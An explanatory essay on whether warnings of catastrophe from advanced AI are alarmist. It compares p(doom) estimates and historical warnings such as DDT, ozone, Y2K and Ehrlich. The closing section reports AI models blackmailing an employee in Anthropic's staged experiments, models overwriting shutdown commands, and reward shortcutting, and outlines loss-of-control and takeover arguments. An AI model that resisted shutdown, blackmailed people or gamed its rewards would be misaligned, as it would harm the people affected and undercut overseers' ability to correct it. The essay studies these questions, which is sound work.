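# Warnings of Catastrophe from Advanced AI and the Charge of Alarmism

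## What the warnings say and what "alarmist" means

Warnings that machines might escape human control are about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three founders of the field, all gave one, but for decades few people outside the field paid attention, until the language models of the 2020s. In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and soon repeated the claim on television. Some of the most cited computer scientists alive share the worry, while others of similar standing think it absurd. Many people who side with theilatter call the warnings alarmist.

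Alarmism means raising more alarm than the evidence available at the time supports. Judging whether a warning is alarmist therefore requires knowing what the speaker predicted and on what grounds.

Much of the argument depends on tail risk, a term from finance for an outcome that people judge unlikely but so severe that it can dominate a decision. People usually weigh such an outcome by its expected loss, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of an event that kills 8 billion people has an expected loss of 80 million lives. So a person can think a catastrophe very improbable and still want governments to spend heavily on preventing it. The obvious worry is that this calculation will give priority to any scenario that is terrible enough, however weak the evidence for its probability.

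### Three kinds of catastrophe

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, offers a convenient map. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, has the reader imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, turning up somewhere in the world around 2027, and then asks what a national security adviser ought to fear. The country might have hostile aims of its own. A dictator or a rogue company might own it. Terrorists might hire its inhabitants. (Amodei also lists economic upheaval and the general shock of rapid change, which attract the charge of alarmism less often.)

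*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, defines loss of control as a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be capable of undermining control, they must tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed them with enough access to do damage. The tendency could come from misalignment, a difference between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. In one small experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody had intended this, and nobody could have seen the error while the coin stayed in place. The fear is that the same kind of error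 could occur in a system able to hide what it is doing and copy itself elsewhere. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but well short of the level required. Loss of control does not have to mean extinction. The irreversible cases in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) include dystopias and futures in which people survive but no longer matter.

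Warnings about concentration of power concern the people who control the AI. In this scenario, the AI works exactly as its operators wish, and a small group uses it to gain irreversible control over a country or the world. Anyone seizing a state has always needed soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom might refuse to help. Machines that do their jobs would remove that check. Fixing misalignment would not prevent such a takeover and could make the danger worse, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey people trying to seize power.

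Catastrophic misuse is the fear that people such as terrorists will use AI to cause mass harm, and the standard example is an engineered pathogen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the work of an expert panel, distinguishes two routes: AI could help non-experts make weapons that already exist, and it could help experts make new ones. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a much weaker result than finding that the models did give such help, and both sides of the argument tend to forget the difference.

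A reason to dismiss one of these scenarios often doesn't apply to another. For example, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) treats extinction by 2030 as fantasy but calls the concentration of power in the leading AI companies highly dangerous.

### Who counts as a doomer

People mostly use "doomer" to describe others rather than themselves. The researchers interviewed for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* would more readily call themselves advocates of AI safety. The label covers anyone who takes AI-caused extinction seriously, including people who disagree about nearly everything else.

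People usually express their disagreement about this risk as p(doom), the probability they give that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. "Existential catastrophe" means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, but not everyone uses it that way. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some people mean literal extinction, while others count the collapse of civilisation. The time span and conditions also vary between estimates. Sources can even report different figures for the same person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at about 50%, while Axios lists him at 10 to 20% and quotes his remark that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

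Still, the estimates can be grouped into recognisable positions. The mildest is that extinction is plausible enough to act on. Amodei and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, both belong in this group. Axios reports that Amodei puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%. According to Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three. People in this group generally want safeguards and preparation while development continues or slows.

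Others think doom is about as likely as not, or more likely. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites two former OpenAI researchers: Paul Christiano, who spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. An 80% chance is too high to call a "tail risk".

The strongest warning is that advanced AI will almost certainly cause human extinction unless the world stops developing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state this view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability at 99.99%. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

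These positions rest on different arguments as well as different numbers. The classic argument for near-certainty is that power is useful for almost any task, so a model trained on enough varied tasks will learn to seek power in general, eventually at humanity's expense. Amodei rejects this as a vague conceptual argument that its supporters mistake for proof. Amodei says Anthropic's research shows models with a jumble of humanlike motives picked up from human writing, rather than the single-minded pursuit of one goal. But Amodei keeps a weaker argument. Models develop strange behaviours that nobody intended, some of those behaviours will be persistent and some destructive, and the damage could grow as models become more capable. This argument doesn't depend on any particular story about how things go wrong, so refuting Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't refute Amodei. In much of the public dispute,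 critics rebut Yudkowsky and Soares and claim to have rebutted Amodei too.

### Five complaints in one word

The critics are a mixed group as well. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) separates denial, the view that there is no danger worth discussing, from scepticism, which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. The distinction is useful, but the paper is partisan. It sorts the critics' arguments by the kind of mistake involved, which assumes there is one. Dividing the critics by their complaint is more neutral. "Alarmist" can mean at least five different complaints, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to another.

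Some critics accept the question as legitimate but think the stated probabilities are too high. Marcus expects superintelligent machines eventually, but thinks no one has given a sophisticated explanation of how a machine with a motive would manage to kill every human being. The relevant evidence is what AI systems can do, how they behave in tests, and how hard it is to wipe out a species spread over a whole planet. Expert opinion helps less than one would hope. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with basic safety concepts were also the least worried. Their unfamiliarity may explain their lack of worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read the safety literature.

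A more radical complaint is that the method behind the number is worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions. An astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the physics is well understood, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Estimates of extinction risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

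A forecaster's track record doesn't help either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a standard scoring rule it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related complaint, as its title suggests. If the complaint about method is right, it also applies to confident low estimates, and a p(doom) of zero is no better supported than one of 99.99%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude only that governments should not base policy on such estimates, though they suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are the ones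 who go into AI.

People may also doubt a warning because the speaker stands to gain from it. Alexander distinguishes three versions of this suspicion: that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous, that they want to distract the public from present harms, and that they are after regulatory capture, meaning rules that shut out their competitors. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball takes the more general view that the industry itself has imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. One can test the suspicion by asking what a speaker stands to gain, whether he said the same thing before he had a stake, and whether people without a stake agree. Alexander points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. People who reject the warnings can have interests too. Barnett and colleagues run an AI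 company, LeCun runs another, and *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes industry insiders promoting the attacks on people who warn. An interest is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but it does not make what they say false.

A fourth complaint is that the warning does harm. Ball (2026) states one version in his title, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Other critics worry about frightening people for nothing. Marcus argues that every claim that AI will kill everyone brings in more venture capital, so the doomers have enriched the companies they fear. These are claims about cause and effect in politics and markets, and they call for evidence on where attention and money went. They are also independent of whether the warning is true, since even a true warning can do harm.

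The last meaning of "alarmist" concerns tone. Amodei, who is not complacent about AI risk himself, criticizes people who think about it "in a quasi-religious way" and who called for extreme measures in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify them. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls most of the doomer scenarios preposterous, but insists that attacking an idea is not attacking a person (Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*). Facts about AI can't settle a complaint about tone, which may be why the complaint is so common. Tone affects whether people listen to a warning, but it is hardly a reason to heed or dismiss one.

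Particular episodes put pressure on particular complaints:

- The experiments of 2025 in which AI models resorted to blackmail, and the incidents of 2026, bear on probability, and also on method, since critics doubt that a staged test is evidence of anything.
- A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups raises the question of probability for a danger with no AI precedent.
- The extinction statement of 2023 tests the complaints about probability and distraction.
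- California's bills on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, test probability together with harm, here the cost of precautions that may prove needless.
- *AI 2027*, a scenario with dates attached, is the best available test of method.
- The language models GPT-2 and Claude Mythos, which OpenAI and Anthropic held back as too dangerous for general release, test the complaint about interest.
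- The dispute of autumn 2026 involves all five, with tone the loudest.

### Judging a warning by what people knew

A danger can be real or not, and people can act on a warning or not. That gives four outcomes.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| People heeded a warning | Justified warning | False alarm |
| There was no warning, or people ignored it | Miss | Justified calm |

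The table describes how a society did, and an individual can do better or worse than that. Someone who gave a sound warning that everybody ignored was still justified, though the result was a miss. Policymakers have to choose a row before they know the column, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected.

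"Real" has to mean that there was a serious risk at the time, whether or not the disaster then happened. Russian roulette is dangerous even for the five players in six who survive it. A warning that people heed may also prevent the disaster and then look like a false alarm to outsiders.

Suppose ten people warn of ten independent disasters, and each correctly estimates the risk at 10%. On average, one of the disasters will happen and nine will not. There is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none will happen. A journalist could then write a persuasive article accusing all ten experts of raising false alarms, even though their estimates were correct.

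Outcomes are evidence about whether the warners' estimates were right, but each one is weak evidence. If a sceptic had put each of those risks at 1%, the chance of ten quiet outcomes would have been about 90%, against 35% on the warners' figures. Ten quiet outcomes therefore favour the sceptic by about 2.6 to 1. One would favour him by only 1.1 to 1, and fifty by more than 100 to 1. These ratios hold only if the warnings are independent, and warnings about AI mostly are not. When fifty people repeat one argument in the same year, their warnings are closer to one forecast than to fifty.

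An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a doctor whose patient is taking an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, and nothing happens. He gives the same warning at 250 mg and at 500 mg, and by then the patient has decided that he is a fraud. The patient takes 1,000 mg and dies. It seems right that the doctor never made a failed prediction, because he never said that any given dose would kill. But each safe dose should have made him somewhat less afraid of the next small increase, and a doctor who can name no dose that would change his mind has given his patient very little guidance.

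The mistake has been common in the AI debate. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that imminent AGI (AI that can do whatever humans can do) was "now effectively proven wrong". This was a fair criticism of anyone who had predicted AGI in 2025, but it was irrelevant to the concerns of most of the people he was criticising. The case for concern "isn't about imminence", as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell put it in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of thinking that a disaster vindicates someone who predicted it without evidence.

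If a warning of extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it. Every extinction warning that people can look back on will therefore have been followed by survival, however small or large the risk was. Warnings of smaller disasters are much easier to test, because survivors can compare them with what happened.

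## Earlier warnings outside AI and how they turned out

People who call the AI warnings alarmist often point out that experts have predicted disasters before and been wrong. It is hard to find out how often this happens, because nobody keeps a register of warnings. The best-known attempt at a count is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter of the European Environment Agency's report *Late lessons from early warnings*.

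### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks to find cases in which someone claimed that a government had regulated a danger to health or the environment that did not exist. They found 88 and compared each with the conclusions of scientific bodies such as the World Health Organization. They classed only four as false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist.

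| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

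The 88 cases don't show that only 5% of all alarms are false, because they are a collection of complaints, mostly from a few critics of regulation, and nobody knows how many warnings of either kind those critics left out. The share of false alarms also depends heavily on how the doubtful cases are counted. Among the cases where regulators acted and the evidence has settled whether the suspected risk existed, 28 were real risks and 4 were false alarms, a false alarm rate of one in eight. If every unsettled case and every unregulated alarm eventually proved false, the share would rise to 47 of 88, or more than half.

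Some of Hansen and Tickner's exclusions are also odd. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, British parents were frightened, and vaccination rates fell. Most people would call that a harmful false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner leave it out because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized how Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) identified false alarms in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, the journal article behind the chapter. Cox complained that they labelled many uncertain risks "real" when no one had demonstrated any harm. For instance, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Cox argued that researchers using criteria like these would find few false alarms even if there were many.

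The study's publisher, the European Environment Agency, was also sympathetic to precaution. Its first volume contained only cases in which real hazards were missed, although the editors invited industry to submit false alarms and received no suitable ones. In the second volume, *More or less precaution?* blames much of the opposition to precaution on vested interests. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how often warnings are false alarms. It does show that lists of famous false alarms are unreliable, since the critics' lists included the ozone hole and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, both of which are real.

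The 1976 warning of a swine flu epidemic was reasonable. In January of that year, a new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the flu of 1918, which had killed at least 40 million people, and scientists believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, turned out to be several times more common among the vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner defend the decision on the evidence of the time. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which would have taken the warning seriously without vaccinating 40 million people. The advisory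 committee never openly debated the idea.

### Four warnings and their critics

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist, argued in *Silent Spring* (1962) that DDT and similar pesticides were building up in food chains, killing birds and fish and endangering people. She did not ask for an end to all insecticides, but *Time* magazine called the book an "emotional and inaccurate outburst" and "hysterically overemphatic", a verdict the magazine recalled with some embarrassment in *Rites of Spring* (2012). A letter to the *New Yorker*, reproduced in the Environment & Society Portal's *The Personal Attacks on Rachel Carson as a Woman Scientist*, accused her of Communist sympathies and said it was "just like a woman to be scared to death of a few little bugs". The chemical company Monsanto replied more seriously in its essay "The Desolate Year". According to Distillations, a history of science magazine,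 the essay argued that without pesticides farmers could not feed a growing population and preventable diseases would go on killing people.

President Kennedy's science advisers investigated Carson's claims and largely supported them in 1963, and the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972. Her claims about birds have held up better than those about human cancer, for which the evidence is still uncertain. Critics have continued to accuse her of alarmism. The Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* traces a later version of the charge, that Carson indirectly killed millions of Africans by depriving them of protection from malaria. This argument is poor because the American ban did not stop other countries from using DDT against malaria, and Carson had warned that heavy spraying breeds resistant insects.

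The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, called the theory "a science fiction tale".

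Between 1979 and 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from more than 16% to between 2 and 4%. A fair-minded observer in 1984 might well have agreed with the critics that Molina and Rowland had exaggerated. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had gone. Chlorine from CFCs was responsible. Molina and Rowland had been right about the danger, but they had not foreseen how the chlorine would react on particles of polar cloud, or where and how fast the ozone would be lost. Governments agreed to phase down CFCs in 1987, and Molina and Rowland shared a Nobel Prize in 1995.

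Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, is the standard example of someone whose warning proved wrong. "The battle to feed all of humanity is over", he wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968), and he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Ehrlich became a television celebrity, and in 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who accused him and others of spreading "false bad news", offered him a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay if they cost less. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but all five prices fell after inflation, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

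The famous bet is weak evidence, because metal prices are a poor guide to famine and because economists who reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The death toll is better evidence. Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, which is terrible but far below the hundreds of millions he predicted. Crediting new varieties of wheat and rice with preventing the disaster doesn't rescue his prediction, because he had written that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs". His alarm also did harm. He had urged America to support compulsory sterilisation in India, and in the mid-1970s, amid a fear of overpopulation that he had helped to spread, the Indian government sterilised millions of people, many of them against their will.

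In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a meeting of central bankers that finance had become more dangerous. Bonuses for steady profits encouraged fund managers and bankers to take risks that earned a little in most years but would lose heavily in a rare one. If such losses came, banks might stop trusting and lending to each other. Rajan thought this created a "greater (albeit still small) probability of a catastrophic meltdown". Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the premise "largely misguided". In 2007 banks did stop lending to each other, and in 2008 the financial system nearly collapsed.

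The crash doesn't prove that Rajan had the probability right, and so many people in finance predict crashes that some will always have done so shortly before one. But the trouble spread between banks in roughly the way he had described, which counts in his favour. Even if there had been no crash by 2010, he would have had a point, because bankers' bonuses would still have rewarded hidden risks.

### How a prevented disaster comes to look like a false alarm

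The year 2000 computer fault, or Y2K, is probably the comparison AI sceptics make most often. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. A few had been warning about this since the 1970s. By the late 1990s the predictions ranged from wrong bills to failing power grids and accidental missile launches. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by the usual estimates. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the warnings had been a hoax.

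A quiet New Year in 2000 was to be expected whether programmers had fixed a serious danger or there had been little to fix. Suppose the chance of a quiet night was 90% in the first case and 95% in the second. The quiet night then favours the sceptics' view by 95 to 90, or about 1.06 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

Better evidence comes from those who made few or no repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less than the United States or Britain and got through the night about as well, as did many small businesses that had done nothing. This is strong evidence against the predictions of collapse, though not quite decisive, because some of these places relied less on computers and suppliers had already corrected software they sold worldwide.

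But the fault was real and could hurt people. When engineers set clocks forward in tests, some systems failed. Years before the date change, a Michigan grocer's tills crashed on credit cards that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that nobody had properly fixed miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results for the risk of Down's syndrome.

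Some of those who warned about Y2K became less pessimistic as the repairs progressed. By late 1999 the American government publicly expected only minor disruption, and Peter de Jager, the consultant who had done most to publicise the fault, was saying that programmers had averted the worst. Someone who merely liked raising alarms would not have lowered the estimate just before the deadline. It seems most plausible that Y2K was a real and expensive fault, that the repairs prevented many failures, and that the end of civilisation was never likely.

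Ozone is easier to judge because scientists can measure the cause of the damage. After governments restricted CFCs, chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s and then fell, which shows that the treaty had an effect. Warnings about AI are more like those about Y2K in this respect. If a company adds safeguards to a model and no disaster follows, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the safeguards were necessary unless someone has tested the same model without them.

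### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Both sides of the AI debate worry that repeated false alarms will make people ignore a true one. Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect mainly with weather warnings, and their results conflict.

Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads against overnight ice. Participants who got advice in which 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms trusted it less and followed it less often than those for whom the figure was 64%, though the effect was moderate.

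Evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed more people where false alarms were more common, with 12 to 29% more deaths for each standard deviation increase in the local share of false alarms. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the American southeast, found no sign that local false-alarm rates predicted whether people took protective action. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The results may differ because the second study relied on people's accounts of how they respond to a siren, which may not match what they do. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

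Random assignment avoids that last problem. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) had British participants decide how much to pay for protection against extreme seasons. People who had seen many false alarms paid less when they received a new warning. But the forecast probability affected their decisions considerably more than the history of false alarms did, and they still paid more when the probability was higher. Similarly, *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* argues that people stop complying with volcano alerts mostly when they take them as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. Experts later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, on Guadeloupe, to have been justified, although the feared eruption never came.

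People can tire of accurate warnings too. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, tracked 17 million mobile devices through more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. In the spring of 2022 Ukrainians moved quickly when alerts sounded. By late summer they reacted far less, and false alarms did not explain the change. The decline was steepest where people had recently spent the longest time under alert. The researchers estimate that 8 to 15% of the civilian casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

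An AI researcher who predicts doom from each new model is likely to lose some listeners, and would probably keep more of them by giving a probability instead. People have a reason to keep heeding tornado sirens because the sirens are correct about a quarter of the time, but warnings of extinction can never build up such a record.

### A checklist for ignored warners

*Warnings* (2017), by the former security officials Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, tries to work out which warners deserve a hearing. It calls such people Cassandras, after the priestess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed, and derives a "Cassandra coefficient" from seven disasters that someone had foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's fraud. Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, had himself warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001.

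Clarke and Eddy's coefficient has 24 factors in four groups. The first group concerns the warning, including whether such a thing has happened before, whether it sounds outlandish, and whether anyone could do something about it. The second concerns the decision makers, who may have a full agenda, lack the expertise to follow the evidence, or think the danger is somebody else's job. The third concerns the warner, who should be a proven technical expert, argue from data, question what most people believe and feel personally responsible. An off-putting personality also fits the pattern and may count in the warner's favour. The fourth concerns the critics, who may have money or a reputation at stake. Clarke and Eddy offer no formula for weighing the factors and leave that to an analyst's judgement, as Garber (2017) explains in a review also titled *Warnings*. In a talk covered by MIT News, Clarke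 added that sound warners give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong.

The checklist mixes the question of whether a warning will be ignored with the question of whether it is true. Shelf Awareness' *Warnings* (2017), a notice of the book, describes the coefficient as a way to assess the risk that decision makers will ignore a warning. A danger that has never occurred and sounds outlandish is easy to ignore, whether or not it is real. Clarke and Eddy derived their factors from warnings that came true, so they cannot tell how many false warnings would have scored just as well.

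In *Book review* (2018), a professional investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor tries applying the list. The warnings about Madoff, which the book counts among its successes, came out as somewhat low priority. For several other warnings, the result was "maybe".

Clarke and Eddy also picked seven possible future dangers. One was a pandemic, which arrived within three years, though many other people had predicted one too. Another was AI, with Eliezer Yudkowsky as the candidate Cassandra. Bayesian Investor considers the account of his concerns fairly good for outsiders, but found two serious mistakes. Clarke and Eddy wrote that nearly every expert expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, within seventy years, when fewer than half did. They also credited Yudkowsky with a plan for checks and balances on AI, which in his scenario would be about as useful as mice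 trying to impose them on humans.

Yudkowsky fits much of the checklist. He warns of a danger that has no precedent and sounds outlandish, he questions nearly everything, and he has devoted his working life to the problem. He fits least well on the factors that bear most directly on whether a warning is true, since he is self-taught and his case in 2017 rested far more on conceptual argument than on data. The checklist is therefore more useful for explaining why officials ignored him than for judging whether they should have.

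Ehrlich is a harder case for the checklist, because an official who applied it in 1968 would have had good reason to believe him. He was a professor who studied animal populations, he had figures on population growth, and he challenged the belief that growth was good. He felt responsible enough to co-found a campaign group. Several of his opponents had ideological reasons to dislike his remedies, and Simon was not an ecologist. Ehrlich even accepted a public test of his views, much as Clarke recommends.

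Clarke and Eddy could answer that they were looking for ignored warners and that Ehrlich appeared on television, but his fame didn't make his forecast any worse. A better objection would have been that his expertise covered only half of it. He predicted that population would grow, which it did, and that food production would fall behind, which was a question for agronomists and economists. Ehrlich also did little to revise his view, and in 2009 he wrote that the book had been too optimistic.

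### Dangers without a precedent

The lack of a precedent for the ozone hole was a bad reason to dismiss Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, because other scientists could test parts of it. Years before anyone saw a hole, researchers could measure in the laboratory how chlorine reacts with ozone and use balloons to look for CFCs in the stratosphere. Ehrlich's forecast depended on how billions of people would respond to scarcity, which no laboratory could test. Warnings about AI involve both kinds of prediction. Researchers can test what a model does when someone tries to shut it down, but not how companies and governments will behave once such models are everywhere.

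The historical cases also involved dangers that people could survive and learn from. The false alarms on Hansen and Tickner's list cost mostly money, and even the real hazards left regulators time to correct a mistake. We can't infer from saccharin or acid rain how often warnings of extinction are false, so neither one in eight nor one in two is a sensible starting estimate for AI.

*Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people the chance to shut it down. Smaller incidents would come earlier, but each would be slightly worse than the last, and the public would get used to them. If this is right, no equivalent of the hole over Antarctica will appear in time to settle the argument. The absence of a clear disaster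 would then be no reassurance, and a critic may fairly ask what would count as reassurance. The best available answer is to test each part of the argument, as the ozone chemists did with theirs, by checking whether AI systems acquire aims that nobody gave them, whether they hide those aims, and whether people can still switch them off.

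## Loss of control: the 2025 blackmail experiments and the 2026 incidents

The fear that people could lose control of AI does not require machines to become conscious or to hate anyone. The argument for it has five steps:

1. Training gives an AI system goals that differ from the ones its developers intended.
2. Those goals, like most goals, give the system a reason to avoid shutdown and to gain resources.
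3. People give capable AI agents wide access to computers, money and the internet.
4. People try to correct the system and fail.
5. Nobody can undo the failure afterwards.

All five steps have to happen, so moderate disagreements about each one add up to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones have happened, ends up with a 33% chance of losing control for good, while someone who gives each step 30% ends up with about 0.2%. The evidence is also much better for some steps than for others.

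### The evidence for each step

The best-supported step in the argument is that training produces unintended goals. Developers can't write down everything they want. King Midas had the same problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then tried to eat, a comparison that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes from Stuart Russell. Many models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a scoring program rewards the attempts it counts as successes. If the program rewards a shortcut, the model learns the shortcut. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) doubts much of the research on dangerous AI behaviour but accepts that a large literature documents errors of this kind, including in language models. Still, a habit of taking shortcuts is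 very different from a stable goal that a system pursues for months across many tasks, and the argument needs something closer to such a goal.

The claim about shutdown and resources was at first based only on reasoning. A system cannot finish its task if it is switched off, and money and computing power help with almost any task, so a system with nearly any goal has some reason to stay on and acquire resources. Philosophers call this argument instrumental convergence, and Amodei says its supporters mistake it for proof. There is now a little experimental evidence. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them midway to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. It is unclear whether this was self-preservation or confusion about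 conflicting instructions.

Nobody needs an experiment to show that people will give AI agents wide access, because companies sell agents for that purpose.

The last two steps, that correction will fail and that the failure will be permanent, rest almost entirely on reasoning. In the usual version of the argument, which Swoboda and colleagues set out, an AI that can improve itself gets better at doing so and soon far exceeds humans at planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software. It could then foresee attempts to stop it and prepare for them. The five steps don't strictly need this explosive growth, since many merely capable systems might also be hard to stop, but permanent failure is much harder to believe without it.

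### The blackmail experiments

The evidence that attracted the most attention in 2025 came from staged scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published that June, is the best-known example. In the study, AI models played an assistant at a fictional company, with an objective to pursue on the company's behalf. From the company's emails, a model could learn that an employee who might block the objective was having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail the employee. Taken at face value, the result supports the argument at two points, because the models used harmful means that nobody had asked for, and they used them against a person who stood in their way.

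Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, think it would be a mistake to take this research at face value. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and caused great excitement by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to go further with a chimp he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he reviewed the recordings and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting the right ones without realising it. Nim's most famous "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly demanded an orange.

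The worry is that AI researchers prompt their models in a similar way. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the researchers admitted in the blackmail study's supplementary material that they had closed off other ways of reaching the objective and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but it provides little evidence of how often they would do so in a less contrived setting.

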